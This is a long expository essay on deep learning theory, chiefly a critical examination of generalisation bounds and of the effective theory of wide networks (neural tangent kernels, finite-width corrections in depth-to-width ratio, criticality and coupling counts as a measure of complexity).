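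In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023), Gastpar and colleagues proved that no bound computed only from the training set and the learned function can be tight for every source of data in the overparameterised setting. To see why, suppose that a class of functions can fit any labels, and that training produces a function h. The correct labels might agree with h everywhere, or they might agree with h on the training examples but be decided by coin tosses elsewhere. The training set and h are the same in both cases, so the bound is too. If it is high enough to be valid in the second case, it is far too high in the first.

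Knowing the training algorithm is not always enough to get a tight bound. Gastpar and colleagues also proved that if an algorithm generalises well on certain sources of data, no bound for it can be tight on all sources. A tight bound therefore has to assume something about the data, which PAC-Bayes bounds do through the prior.

### Do existing bounds already explain deep learning?

Wilson argues that generalisation bounds do explain deep learning, at least the behaviour that people find most puzzling, and writes that understanding it "does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did". Wilson thinks it was a mistake to expect an explanation from the VC dimension or Rademacher complexity, which penalise the size of the whole hypothesis class. PAC-Bayes and description-length bounds allow the class to be arbitrarily large, provided that the trained network has a short description.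 They also pass the test that Zhang and colleagues set, because they give different values for true and random labels.

Wilson attributes training's success in finding such networks to a bias towards simple solutions, which becomes stronger as networks grow. Good solutions may occupy so much more of parameter space than bad ones that the details of the optimiser hardly matter. As evidence, Wilson cites experiments in which researchers drew parameters at random until a network fit the training data. Those networks generalised about as well as ones trained by stochastic gradient descent.

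The bounds refute the claim that no established theory can treat overparameterised networks as simple. It is less clear whether they explain the networks' success. Most of the compression results bound the error of a network that nobody would deploy, and many of the tightest figures count only the information learned after a prior or surrogate had been fitted to much of the data. A bound of 16% also cannot explain why one network has a test error of 1.5% and another 1.8%.

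It is harder to explain why training on natural data leads to networks with short descriptions. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements for language models fall "short of explaining why the complexity is low". Similarly, Göring and colleagues leave open how stochastic gradient descent leads image classifiers to group images of the same class together. A bound takes the trained network as given, so answering either question requires a theory of how training shapes a network.

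## How does the effective theory describe a fully trained network?

The effective theory in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* describes a population of trained networks by the probability distribution of their predictions. In the infinite-width limit, this distribution is Gaussian, and simple formulas give its mean and covariance in terms of the training labels and two kernels. At finite width, the distribution is only nearly Gaussian, with corrections that grow with the ratio of depth to width, r = L/n.

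### Three obstacles

Training moves the parameters from random starting values θ₀ to trained values θ*. The theory begins with the Taylor series of the trained output around θ₀. For a single parameter that moves by Δ = θ* − θ₀, the series is

f(x; θ*) = f + Δf′ + ½Δ²f″ + ⅙Δ³f‴ + …

where f and its derivatives with respect to the parameter have their starting values on the right. With P parameters, f′ becomes the gradient, f″ the P × P matrix of second derivatives, and so on.

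This series is hard to use for three reasons. First, it has infinitely many terms. Second, the terms are random functions of x, because θ₀ is random, and they are statistically dependent, so we need their joint distribution. Third, Δ results from a long training process in which every step depends on the data, the algorithm and all the derivatives.

### How infinite width removes them

A network with one hidden layer of n neurons and a single input number shows why width helps. Let

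f(x) = (1/√n) Σⱼ vⱼ σ(wⱼx)

where σ is a smooth activation function such as tanh, and the weights vⱼ and wⱼ start as independent random numbers of order 1. The sum has n terms with random signs, so it is typically of order √n, and the factor 1/√n brings the output back to order 1.

Each entry of the gradient is of order 1/√n. Gradient descent moves each parameter in proportion to its gradient entry, so each parameter moves by only about 1/√n during training. The table shows how this affects each order of the Taylor series.

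| Order in Δ | Contribution of one neuron | Signs across neurons | Sum over n neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/n | Aligned | 1 |
| Second | 1/n^(3/2) | Random | 1/n |
| Third | 1/n² | Aligned | 1/n |
| Fourth | 1/n^(5/2) | Random | 1/n² |

When n contributions are aligned, their sum is n times a single one, but when their signs are random, it is only about √n times. The signs are random at even orders because those terms contain an odd power of vⱼ, which is as likely to be negative as positive. As n grows, every term after the first-order one vanishes, leaving only f and Δf′. The same holds in deeper networks if the depth stays fixed while the width grows.

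The joint distribution also becomes simple. By the central limit theorem, the starting outputs have a Gaussian distribution with mean zero. Their covariance is the output kernel K(x, x′), the average of f(x)f(x′) over random starting parameters. The gradient matters only through the neural tangent kernel (NTK),

Θ(x, x′) = Σ_μ η_μ (∂f(x)/∂θ_μ)(∂f(x′)/∂θ_μ)

where η_μ is the learning rate of parameter μ. This is a sum of very many small terms, so by the law of large numbers it has almost the same value in every network. It also stays constant during training, since it could change only through the second derivatives.

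That leaves the training process. For the loss ½Σᵢ(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)², one step of gradient descent changes the output at any input x by

−Σᵢ Θ(x, xᵢ)(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)

The NTK therefore measures how much correcting the error on one example changes the prediction for another. However many steps training takes, their total effect at x has the form Σᵢ Θ(x, xᵢ)cᵢ for some numbers cᵢ. Once the network fits every label, these numbers must satisfy

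Σⱼ Θ(xᵢ, xⱼ)cⱼ = yᵢ − f₀(xᵢ) for every training example i

where f₀ is the starting output. If the matrix of NTK values between training inputs is invertible, these equations have exactly one solution. Gradient descent, stochastic gradient descent with a shrinking learning rate and a single large Newton step therefore all end at the same function.

### The distribution of predictions

Let X stand for the N training inputs and y for their labels. Θ_XX and K_XX are the N × N matrices of kernel values between training inputs, and Θ_xX is the row of NTK values between x and the training inputs. Define the N weights

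a(x) = Θ_xX Θ_XX⁻¹

A trained network then predicts

f*(x) = f₀(x) + a(x)(y − f₀(X))

Since f₀ is Gaussian with mean zero, the predictions are Gaussian too, with

mean(x) = a(x)y

cov(x, x′) = K(x, x′) − a(x)K(X, x′) − a(x′)K(X, x) + a(x)K_XX a(x′)ᵀ

The mean prediction at x is a sum of the training labels weighted by a(x), as in ridge regression. At a training input, the weight is 1 for that example and 0 for the others, so the mean equals the label and the variance is zero. The labels do not appear in the covariance, which measures how much trained networks differ from one another, not how far their predictions are from the truth.

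Training only the last layer makes Θ equal to K, and the covariance simplifies to K(x, x′) − K_xX K_XX⁻¹ K_Xx′. This is the posterior covariance from Bayesian inference with the distribution of random starting functions as the prior. Training all the layers generally gives a distribution different from the Bayesian posterior.

The infinite-width solution differs from real networks in two ways. Its final function does not depend on the training algorithm, whereas in practice the algorithm affects the result. The signals in its hidden layers keep their random starting values, so there is no feature learning. *Effective Theory of Deep Neural Networks*, a set of lecture slides by Yaida, calls the infinite-width solution "a useful starting point but not the end of the story".

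### From layer to layer

In a deep network, one computes K and Θ one layer at a time. Suppose the random starting weights have variance C_W/n and the constants have variance C_b, with learning rates η_W/n for the weights and η_b for the constants. Then

K_{ℓ+1}(x, x′) = C_b + C_W⟨σ(z)σ(z′)⟩

Θ_{ℓ+1}(x, x′) = η_b + η_W⟨σ(z)σ(z′)⟩ + C_W⟨σ′(z)σ′(z′)⟩ Θ_ℓ(x, x′)

where the angle brackets denote an average over Gaussian variables z and z′ whose variances and covariance come from K_ℓ. In the equation for Θ, the first two terms are the effect of training layer ℓ + 1 itself. The last term is the effect of training the earlier layers, which reaches the output through layer ℓ + 1.

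Repeating these equations over many layers can make signals explode or vanish. For ReLU neurons, ⟨σ(z)²⟩ is half the variance of z, so with C_b = 0 each layer multiplies K(x, x) by C_W/2. Over 50 layers, C_W = 1.8 shrinks K(x, x) to about 0.5% of its starting value, and C_W = 2.2 makes it about 117 times larger. Criticality is the choice of C_W and C_b that prevents exponential changes in the signals and in the gradients that train the early layers. For ReLU it requires C_b = 0 and C_W = 2, which keeps K(x, x) constant. For tanh it requires C_b = 0 and C_W = 1, and K(x, x) then falls only as 1/ℓ. Some activation functions, including the sigmoid, have no critical setting.

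### One training point and one test point

The simplest prediction problem has one training input x₊ with label y and one test input x₋. Roberts, Yaida and Hanin solve it for a deep, infinitely wide ReLU network at criticality, with inputs of equal length that point in different directions. With a single training point, the weight a(x₋) is the ratio Θ(x₋, x₊)/Θ(x₊, x₊).

The kernel equation determines the angle ψ between the two inputs' signals in each layer:

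cos ψ_{ℓ+1} = cos ψ_ℓ + (1/π)(sin ψ_ℓ − ψ_ℓ cos ψ_ℓ)

For small angles this is approximately ψ_{ℓ+1} = ψ_ℓ − ψ_ℓ²/(3π), so the angle shrinks like 3π/ℓ. Deep in the network, the two inputs produce nearly the same signals, and K(x₋, x₊) approaches K(x₊, x₊).

The NTK behaves differently. When both arguments are the same input, each layer adds the same amount g, so Θ_ℓ(x₊, x₊) = gℓ. For two different inputs, the contribution of the earlier layers loses a little at every step. A neuron passes on a change only if it is active for both inputs, which reduces the factor in front of Θ_ℓ from 1 to 1 − ψ_ℓ/π, or about 1 − 3/ℓ. Writing T_ℓ for Θ_ℓ(x₋, x₊), this gives

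T_{ℓ+1} ≈ (1 − 3/ℓ)T_ℓ + g

Trying the solution T_ℓ = qℓ gives q = −3q + g, so q = g/4. The weight a(x₋) therefore tends to 1/4, and the formulas for the mean and variance give

mean = y/4

variance = K − 2 × ¼K + (¼)²K = (9/16)K

where K is the output kernel of a single input.

Before training, a very deep network gives both inputs almost the same output f₀. Training changes the output at x₊ by y − f₀ and the output at x₋ by a quarter as much, so the trained network predicts ¾f₀ + ¼y at x₋. With y = 1 and K = 1, these predictions have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.75 across random initialisations.

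The recursions approach the limit slowly. If the inputs are perpendicular and all weights train at the same rate while the constants stay fixed, the recursions give a weight of about 0.32 at ten layers, with a variance of 0.56K. For inputs that start at a small angle ψ, the limiting behaviour begins only around layer 3π/ψ, or about layer 94 when ψ is 0.1 radians.

Roberts, Yaida and Hanin see this result as a good balance between bias and variance, because neither grows or vanishes with depth. Away from criticality, the variance can grow exponentially, or the networks can lose the ability to tell inputs apart. Training only the last layer of a very deep ReLU network has a similar drawback even at criticality, because a(x₋) then tends to 1 and the variance to 0, so all such networks predict y for every input.

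The example shows how depth and starting weights shape a prediction, but the limit at criticality is crude. The average prediction is y at the training point and y/4 at every other input of the same length, however close it is to the training point, so a network in this limit can no longer use the distance between inputs.

### The first correction in 1/n

To describe networks of finite width, the theory expands the distribution of trained outputs in powers of 1/n:

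p(f*) = p₀(f*) + p₁(f*)/n + p₂(f*)/n² + …

Here p₀ is the Gaussian distribution above. Roberts, Yaida and Hanin calculate p₁ and drop the rest.

In the table of Taylor terms, the second- and third-order terms contribute at order 1/n, whereas the fourth and higher derivatives first contribute at order 1/n². The output and its first three derivatives are therefore enough to describe the trained network to order 1/n.

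The extra derivatives make the NTK change during training. The differential of the NTK (dNTK) gives its first-order change under a small training step, and combines second derivatives with gradients. Two ddNTKs describe how the dNTK changes, and contain the third derivatives and pairs of second derivatives. The NTK now varies from one random initialisation to another. Because the NTK changes in response to the data, the network can learn features.

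The training equations are no longer linear, but they can still be solved because the nonlinear terms are small. The solution is the infinite-width formula, with the network's own NTK at initialisation in place of Θ, plus terms that contain products of two or three training errors.

The final function depends on how the network was trained. The coefficients of the new terms differ between gradient descent and a method that reaches the minimum in two large steps, and for gradient descent they depend on the learning rate. Two networks with the same starting parameters can therefore both fit every label and still make different predictions on new inputs.

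The other is that the mean prediction is no longer proportional to the labels. At infinite width, doubling every label doubles the mean prediction. At order 1/n, the ddNTKs add terms that are cubic in the labels, so doubling the labels makes those terms eight times larger.

### Why the corrections grow with depth

The corrections already exist before training, and following one input through a ReLU network at criticality shows where they come from. Once the signals in one layer are known, the sums that enter the neurons of the next layer are independent Gaussian variables. They all have the same variance,

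Q = (2/n) Σⱼ σ(zⱼ)²

where the zⱼ are the sums that entered the previous layer's neurons. At infinite width Q always equals K. At finite width it is an average of n random numbers, so it comes out slightly too high in some networks and slightly too low in others.

Each further layer multiplies Q by a random factor with mean 1 and variance 5/n. The 5 arises because 2σ(z)², for z of variance 1, has mean 1 and mean square 6. A network with L layers has L − 1 such factors, and they are independent, so

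variance of Q/K = (1 + 5/n)^(L−1) − 1 ≈ 5L/n = 5r

The size of the corrections depends on the ratio of depth to width because deepening the network adds factors, while widening it makes each factor less random.

The output is thus a Gaussian variable whose variance Q is itself random. Mixing bell curves of slightly different widths produces more values near zero, and more very large ones, than a single bell curve with the same variance. If the network has several outputs, they share the same Q, so an unusually large value of one makes large values of the others more likely. Physicists would say that the outputs interact, and field theory terms are common in this literature. *Criticality in Neural Network Function Space through Wilsonian Fixed Points* (2026) argues that treating finite-width corrections only as technical errors around the infinite-width limit understates their importance.

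Connected correlators measure how far a distribution is from Gaussian. They are combinations of averages that are zero for a Gaussian distribution when they involve more than two outputs. For a single output, scaled so that its variance is 1, the four-point and six-point terms are

D₄ = ⟨f⁴⟩/3 − 1

D₆ = ⟨f⁶⟩/15 − ⟨f⁴⟩ + 2

Roberts, Yaida and Hanin calculate both for deep linear networks, which have no activation function. When L and n are large and r is fixed,

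D₄ = e^(2r) − 1 ≈ 2r

D₆ = e^(6r) − 3e^(2r) + 2 ≈ 12r²

The terms of first order in r cancel in D₆, leaving 18r² − 6r² = 12r². When r is small, the six-point term is therefore much smaller than the four-point term, and terms with more points are smaller still. It therefore makes sense to keep only the first correction.

For ReLU networks the four-point term is about 5r, which agrees with the calculation of Q, and for deep tanh networks it is about ⅔r. Applying the same method to the third power of Q gives a six-point term of 75r² for ReLU. The table compares these formulas with the exact values for a network with L = 10 and n = 1,000, where r is 0.01.

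| Network | Term | Formula | Value at r = 0.01 | Exact value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep linear | Four-point | 2r | 0.020 | 0.018 |
| Deep linear | Six-point | 12r² | 0.0012 | 0.00096 |
| ReLU | Four-point | 5r | 0.050 | 0.046 |
| ReLU | Six-point | 75r² | 0.0075 | 0.0061 |

The exact values are lower mainly because a ten-layer network has only nine random factors. The Gaussian description is already good for this network, and the first correction accounts for most of the remaining difference.

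The coefficients matter more in narrower networks. Roberts, Yaida and Hanin estimate that the error left after the first correction is about r², which is 1% for L = 10 and n = 100. In a ReLU network of that shape, however, the four-point term is 0.55 and the first correction gives 0.45, which leaves an error of 0.10, or ten times r². The error in a trained prediction has different coefficients, but r² alone is still only a rough guide to its size.

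### Shallow, deep and too deep

The ratio r separates three kinds of network. If r is close to zero, the Gaussian description is accurate, but the network hardly learns features. If r is small but not negligible, the first correction gives a good description, and the network can learn features. If r is large, the random factors dominate, and a few averages can't usefully describe the network.

Criticality controls only the average of Q, so it cannot make up for too much depth. When a ReLU network's depth and width are equal (r = 1) and both large, the average of Q/K is still 1. But the logarithm of Q/K has a mean of about −2.5, so Q is below about 8% of K in half of all networks, and a few networks with enormous signals bring the average up to 1. Networks this deep relative to their width are very difficult to train. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, allow a network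 to be deeper before this problem appears.

The order in which width and depth go to infinity also matters. Making the width infinite at a fixed depth gives a Gaussian distribution, while making the depth infinite at a fixed width gives chaotic outputs. Statements about "large" networks are therefore ambiguous unless they specify how depth and width grow together.

Other researchers have reached similar conclusions by different routes. *The edge of chaos* (2021) constructs a field theory for both ordinary deep networks and recurrent ones, which apply the same layer repeatedly. It also finds that departures from a Gaussian distribution grow with depth and shrink with width. *Structures of Neural Network Effective Theories* (2023) uses diagrams like those of particle physics to make finite-width corrections easier to calculate for untrained networks. *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?* (2021)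 points out that, because of these corrections, a narrower network has fewer parameters but a more complicated theoretical description.

### What the theory assumes

The results require initial weights that are random and independent, with variances that shrink as 1/n, and learning rates that keep the NTK of order 1. Other ways of scaling the weights and learning rates with width can lead to a different limit where features change even at infinite width. The detailed calculations are for fully connected networks, although the method extends to other architectures.

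The formulas also describe networks at the end of training, when they fit every label exactly. With squared loss, this end point is well defined. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, has no minimum at finite outputs when each label assigns all the probability to one class, because larger outputs can always reduce it further. The theory then applies only if one softens the labels or stops training early. The finite-width solution is worked out for squared loss, and Roberts, Yaida and Hanin only conjecture that its general form holds for every training algorithm.

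The theory also assumes that the data stay fixed while the width grows. It estimates the size of each term in powers of n, but does not track powers of N, the number of training examples. This can matter because random variation in the NTK affects predictions through the inverse matrix Θ_XX⁻¹. If Θ_XX has very small eigenvalues, as it may when many training inputs are similar, a small change in the NTK can change the prediction a lot. A network of width 1,000 trained on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 has far more training examples than neurons per layer, so a small r does not by itself guarantee small corrections.

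The book has no experimental plots showing how well the formulas work in such cases. Roberts and Yaida write in the preface that they checked all the formulas numerically but left out the results because readers can easily repeat the checks.

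## How does the effective theory count complexity, and does its argument hold?

Roberts, Yaida and Hanin measure the complexity of an overparameterised network by counting its data-dependent couplings, the quantities that specify the distribution of trained predictions over random starting points. For M training and test inputs, this number grows as M² at infinite width and as M⁴ with the first correction for finite width, so a wider network is simpler by this measure. The count shows why a theory can describe very large networks, but it cannot explain why they generalise, because it is the same for true and random labels.

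### Exchanging parameters for couplings

The Epilogue of their book makes the argument by contrasting two descriptions of a network. The microscopic description lists the network's P parameters. The macroscopic description averages over the random starting parameters and gives the probability distribution of the trained outputs. As the network gets wider, the microscopic description gets longer and the macroscopic one gets shorter. At infinite width, P is infinite, but the distribution is Gaussian and depends only on the training labels, the output kernel K and the neural tangent kernel (NTK) Θ.

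Roberts, Yaida and Hanin call this exchange the microscopic-macroscopic duality. They conclude that the complexity of an overparameterised network is its number of couplings, not parameters. By this measure larger networks are simpler, so their success no longer conflicts with Occam's razor.

A coupling is the value of one of the theory's functions at a particular set of inputs. K and Θ are functions of two inputs. The first correction in 1/n adds eleven functions, each of four inputs:

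| Quantity | Where the four inputs come from | Functions |
|---|---|---|
| Four-point term of the outputs | Four outputs | 1 |
| Correlation of the NTK with pairs of outputs | Two from the NTK, two from the outputs | 2 |
| Variance of the NTK | Two from each of two NTKs | 2 |
| Correlation of the dNTK with an output | Three from the dNTK, one from the output | 2 |
| Averages of the two ddNTKs | Four from each ddNTK | 4 |

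### The count for 1,000 inputs

Take M = 1,000 inputs, of which N = 800 are for training, and a network with 10 outputs. The labels are 800 × 10 = 8,000 numbers. K is symmetric, so it has 1,000 × 1,001/2 = 500,500 different entries, and so does Θ. The infinite-width description therefore needs

8,000 + 500,500 + 500,500 = 1,009,000 numbers

A function of four inputs can take up to 1,000⁴ = 10¹² values. Symmetries reduce this to about 1.25 × 10¹¹ different values for the four-point term, but there are eleven functions, so 10¹² is still the right order of magnitude. The second correction adds functions of six inputs and about 10¹⁸ numbers. The last two columns of the table give a rough estimate of the remaining error, rᵏ⁺¹ with r = L/n, ignoring the coefficients.

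| Corrections included | Inputs per coupling | Numbers needed | Error at r = 0.01 | Error at r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1,009,000 | 1% | 10% |
| First | 4 | about 10¹² | 0.01% | 1% |
| First and second | 6 | about 10¹⁸ | 0.0001% | 0.1% |
| Up to order k | 2k + 2 | about 10⁶ᵏ⁺⁶ | 0.01ᵏ⁺¹ | 0.1ᵏ⁺¹ |

The book's general formula has 2k inputs per coupling at order 1/nᵏ, which seems to be a slip for 2k + 2. The printed formula would give M² for the first correction and M⁴ for the second, but the book's own counts are M⁴ and M⁶. The value 2k + 2 also fits the way the correlators shrink with width, since the connected correlator of 2m outputs first appears at order 1/nᵐ⁻¹.

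Roberts, Yaida and Hanin call the infinite-width description sparse and the first correction nearly sparse. These terms are reasonable in comparison with an arbitrary distribution of 1,000 outputs, which could have a separate coupling for every subset of the inputs, or about 10³⁰¹ in all, but they are less apt in comparison with the parameter count P. The smallest network in the random-label experiments had 1,209,866 parameters. For the 60,000 training and test images of CIFAR-10, the infinite-width description takes 3.6 billion numbers, and the first correction takes about 10¹⁹. The macroscopic description of a real network on a real data set is therefore usually far longer than the list of parameters. The duality concerns the direction in which each length changes as the network widens.

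### Three regimes of depth to width

The ratio r determines how many corrections one needs, and through them the count. Yaida labels the three regimes "not deep", "effectively-deep" and "overly-deep".

The M² description is accurate when r is close to zero, and the M⁴ description when r is small but large enough for some feature learning. When r is large, the number of couplings becomes enormous. At r = 0.5, for example, an error of 0.1% requires nine corrections, or about 10⁶⁰ numbers for 1,000 inputs. Even that description would describe any single network poorly, because networks in this regime vary so much between random initialisations.

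From this the Epilogue infers that useful networks should be sparse, which favours large models, but not so sparse that they lose their depth. It calls near-sparsity "perhaps the most important inductive bias of deep learning". (An inductive bias is a tendency of a learning method to prefer some functions over others that fit the data equally well.)

The inference is less rigorous than the calculations before it. It shows that the middle regime is compatible with practitioners' use of networks that are both wide and deep, but it does not compare the test errors of networks with M², M⁴ and M⁶ descriptions. The number of couplings would also be a crude measure for such a comparison, because it changes in jumps and depends on the accuracy required. A network with r = 0.01 has about a million couplings if an error of 1% is acceptable and about 10¹² if it is not. Two networks with r = 0.02 and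 r = 0.05 may have the same number of couplings, although the corrections are 2.5 times as large in the second. Within a regime, r is more informative than the number of couplings.

The Epilogue also appeals to scaling laws, which describe how models improve regularly with size. In one that it cites, the best number of training samples grows more slowly than P. The argument does not obviously apply to the language models that Finzi and colleagues took as typical, because those have more training tokens than parameters.

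### The optimal ratio r*

An appendix to the book estimates how deep a network of a given width should be. It uses mutual information, which measures how much one learns about one set of random quantities by observing another:

I(A, B) = S(A) + S(B) − S(A, B)

where S is the entropy, the average of −ln p. At infinite width the neurons of one layer are independent, so the mutual information between any two groups of them is zero. At finite width it is positive, because the neurons share the random variance Q.

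Roberts, Yaida and Hanin consider an untrained network with one input, and divide its n_out outputs into two equal groups. The mutual information between the groups is

I = (n_out²/32)(νr)² − (n_out²(20 + 3n_out)/192)(νr)³ + …

where ν is the coefficient of the four-point term: 2 for linear networks, 5 for ReLU and ⅔ for tanh. The first term grows with depth and the second shrinks the total. Setting the derivative to zero gives the optimal ratio

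r* = 4/((20 + 3n_out)ν)

The justification for this goal is an analogy with unsupervised learning, in which a network learns from unlabelled data. Some unsupervised methods train the network to maximise mutual information. The table gives the depth that r* implies for a network of width 1,000.

| Activation | r* for 10 outputs | Depth | r* for 1,000 outputs | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.040 | 40 | 0.00066 | 0.7 |
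| ReLU | 0.016 | 16 | 0.00026 | 0.3 |
| tanh | 0.120 | 120 | 0.00199 | 2 |

The formula gives reasonable depths for 10 outputs, but for 1,000 outputs, as in ImageNet classification, its recommended depth for a ReLU network is less than one layer.

The estimate of r* is the value that maximises an expression of the form Ar² − Br³. At that maximum, the correction Br³ is always two thirds the size of the leading term, and nothing ensures that the omitted terms are small. The book defends the estimate on the grounds that νr* is small, but the coefficients in the series grow with the number of outputs, which offsets the smallness of νr*.

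For a ReLU network we can check the result without the series. For a given Q, the outputs for one input are independent, and ln Q varies between networks with a variance of about 5r. With 10 outputs, each group of five yields an estimate of ln Q with an error variance of about 0.49. All the mutual information comes from these two estimates. If we treat them as Gaussian, it is

I ≈ −½ ln(1 − ρ²), with ρ = 5r/(5r + 0.49)

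This is about 0.01 nats at r = 0.016, 0.15 at r = 0.1 and 0.88 at r = 1. It keeps rising because every extra layer makes Q more variable, and so one group more informative about the other. The peak at r* appears only because the series stops after two terms.

The book also gives a more modest reading that still holds, in which r* marks roughly where the expansion in r stops working. *Meta-Principled Family of Hyperparameter Scaling Strategies* (Yaida, 2022) later described the optimal ratio as a trade-off between the benefit of feature learning and the drawback of larger differences between randomly initialised networks. This plausibly explains why some middle depth should be best, but the formula for r* does not include training, labels or test error.

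The book's treatment of residual connections fares better. Suppose that each layer adds γ times its input to its output, with γ between 0 and 1. For ReLU networks at criticality, the coefficient becomes

ν = (1 − γ²)(5 − γ²)

With γ² = 0.9 this is 0.41 instead of 5, so a network can be about twelve times deeper before the corrections reach the same size. This conclusion depends only on the size of the fluctuations. A second conclusion, that residual connections are harmful in networks shallower than the ordinary r*, depends on the peak in mutual information.

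### Experiments on depth and width

Some recent experiments on language models vary depth and width, though they do not test r*. *The Depth Delusion* (2026) trained transformer language models at a fixed width of 512 and reports losses of 3.945, 3.543, 3.435 and 3.468 for depths of 2, 8, 16 and 24 layers. The loss was lowest at 16 layers. The effective theory would lead one to expect a best depth at fixed width, although the rise in loss from 16 to 24 layers is small.

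The best model in the study had 16 layers and a width of 1,536, a depth-to-width ratio r of about 1:100, which the paper presents as strong support for wide architectures. But this was also the widest model tested at that depth, and the loss was still falling as width increased, so the ratio may reflect the range of widths tested. The paper's own rule also does not keep r constant. It puts the critical depth near 16 at width 512 and near 23 for GPT-3, which has 96 layers and a width of 12,288. If r stayed at its width-512 value, GPT-3's critical depth would be about 384.

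*Depth Memory* (2026) compares models of different shapes with the same number of parameters. At 400 million parameters, its proposed architecture, LDM, worked best with moderate ratios of width to depth. At 1.6 billion, LDM kept improving as the models became deeper and narrower, but a rival design, HC, no longer did. The best shape depended on both architecture and scale. The dependence on architecture fits the effective theory, because ν changes with the connections between layers, but it also means that no single value of r works as a general rule.

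### When widening does not simplify

The ratio r controls the corrections only under the scaling of weights and learning rates that the book assumes, known as neural-tangent scaling. Yaida extended the theory to a family of scalings with a parameter s between 0 and 1. Raising s makes the outputs of the untrained network smaller, with the learning rate adjusted so that they still reach normal size during training. Neural-tangent scaling is s = 0, and s = 1 is maximal-update scaling, which other researchers designed to preserve feature learning in wide networks. The size of the leading change in the NTK is then proportional to

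L/n¹⁻ˢ

For a network with 10 layers, widening has very different effects:

| Scaling | L/n¹⁻ˢ at width 1,000 | L/n¹⁻ˢ at width 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| s = 0 (neural-tangent) | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| s = ½ | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| s = 1 (maximal-update) | 10 | 10 |

At s = 1 the width drops out, leaving the Taylor series without a small parameter. The series therefore can't be cut off after a few terms, and the list of couplings has no natural end at any width. Another method might still give a short description of such networks, but it would count complexity differently. "Wider is simpler" is thus a claim about networks under a particular scaling, not about wide networks in general.

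A reader raised a similar objection in the discussion of jylin04's summary of the book, which the book's authors had endorsed. The reader argued that the neural-tangent choice is "rather suboptimal" and that other choices allow feature learning even at infinite width. Yaida's answer in the 2022 paper is that every scaling in the family can preserve feature learning if depth grows with width so that L/n¹⁻ˢ stays fixed. For s = 0, this keeps r constant, so the number of corrections needed stays the same as the network grows. A model scaled up this way gains parameters without becoming simpler by the book's count. Yaida considered it an open question which scaling works best in practice.

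### Why the count cannot explain generalisation

In ordinary regression, extra parameters are a risk because each one gives the model more freedom to fit noise. Extra couplings don't add this freedom, because they are computed from the inputs, the architecture and a few settings, without the labels. A dataset of 1,000 images with 2,352 numbers each contains 2.36 million numbers, including labels, and all 10¹² couplings of the first correction follow from those numbers and the network's design. The M⁴ list is a million times longer than the M² list but contains almost no further information.

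The M² list is also longer than its purpose requires. At infinite width, every trained network reproduces the 8,000 training labels exactly. For the 200 test inputs, the Gaussian distribution has 2,000 means, one for each pair of input and output, and 20,100 covariances, which are the same for all ten outputs. Together with the labels, that makes 30,100 numbers, which specify the same distribution as the book's 1,009,000. The kernels in the longer list can be reused for other labels, but the example shows that the count depends on how one writes the distribution down.

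There are also more than 1,200 couplings per training example, and the number grows with the test set. One more test image adds 2,002 entries to the two kernels and up to four billion values to each function of four inputs. Roberts, Yaida and Hanin address this growth by comparing it to running a trained network, which takes a number of operations proportional to P for every new input. The comparison is fair, but it treats the count as a measure of the work needed to make predictions, whereas the classical worry about complexity concerned a model's freedom to fit data.

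Zhang and colleagues raise the most damaging objection, which applies to any measure that takes the same value for true and random labels. Replacing the 800 true labels with random ones changes 8,000 numbers on the list and leaves the other 1,001,000 unchanged.

A possible answer, in a footnote to the Epilogue, is that only data without structure needs an exponentially long description. The footnote's reasoning is that M inputs can be given random binary labels in 2ᴹ ways, so each new example doubles the complexity of the description. But 2ᴹ is the number of possible labellings, and recording one takes only M bits. The theory's own infinite-width solution also uses no more couplings to fit random labels than to fit true ones.

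The Epilogue derives no bound on test error, and inserting its count into an existing theorem does not give a useful one. A description-length bound can leave out the kernels because they do not depend on the labels, but it must still include the labels. Listing them adds about 1.07 to the error bound, as it did for 50,000 random ten-way labels, so the bound is vacuous for both true and random labels. The Epilogue also does not discuss double descent. Its count has no special value at the interpolation threshold because it depends on M and the order of the expansion, but not on the ratio of P to N.

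### What the couplings contribute

Roberts, Yaida and Hanin's count is best defended as a measure of how many quantities one must calculate to predict the behaviour of a population of networks. No theory could handle a distribution with 10³⁰¹ free couplings, but people can compute and analyse one with two kernels, or with two kernels and eleven further functions. The count therefore refutes the classical intuition that a model with billions of parameters must be hopelessly complicated in every respect.

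On this reading, the preference for some functions over others lies in the values of the couplings and not in their number. A small example shows how much the values matter. Let the 1,000 inputs fall into two equal classes with labels +1 and −1, with 400 training examples in each. Suppose that Θ is 1 for an input paired with itself, ½ for two different inputs of the same class, and 0 for inputs of different classes. By the infinite-width formula, the average prediction for a new input of class +1 is

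(½ × 400)/(½ + ½ × 400) = 200/200.5 ≈ 0.998

which is almost exactly right. Now set Θ to 0 for every pair of different inputs. The trained networks still fit all 800 labels, but the average prediction for any new input is 0. Both kernels have 500,500 entries, so the count is the same for a network that generalises almost perfectly and one that only memorises.

The first kernel does not guarantee success either. If the training labels are random signs, the 400 labels in a class nearly cancel, and the average prediction for a new input is typically within about 0.05 of zero. Whether a network generalises depends on how well its kernel matches the labels. A measure that combines the kernel and the labels can detect this match, unlike a count of couplings.

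## Can the macroscopic description predict test error?

The infinite-width description can predict test error if we add the distribution of the inputs and the target function (the rule behind the correct labels). A short formula then gives the expected error from the eigenvalues of the neural tangent kernel (NTK) and the target's coefficients along the kernel's eigenfunctions. The formula has been accurate for most kernels that researchers have tried on images, including kernels taken from large networks. But real networks' kernels change during training, and on some tasks these networks need far fewer examples than the formula predicts.

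### From a kernel to a test error

The average prediction of infinitely wide trained networks is Θ_xX Θ_XX⁻¹ y, the kernel regression formula. A ridge penalty α changes it to Θ_xX(Θ_XX + αI)⁻¹ y, and networks that fit every label correspond to α = 0. This prediction depends on the training inputs drawn. A typical test error is an average over such draws, so it depends on the probability distribution of the inputs.

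An eigenfunction φᵢ of the kernel is a function that the kernel merely rescales when we average over that distribution:

average over x′ of Θ(x, x′)φᵢ(x′) = λᵢφᵢ(x)

The eigenvalue λᵢ is the scale factor. Each eigenfunction has mean square 1, and the product of two different ones averages to zero. We can therefore write the target as f = Σᵢ vᵢφᵢ, where vᵢ² is the contribution of φᵢ to the target's mean square. We call an eigenfunction together with its eigenvalue a mode. A linearised network with one output and P parameters has at most P modes with nonzero eigenvalues.

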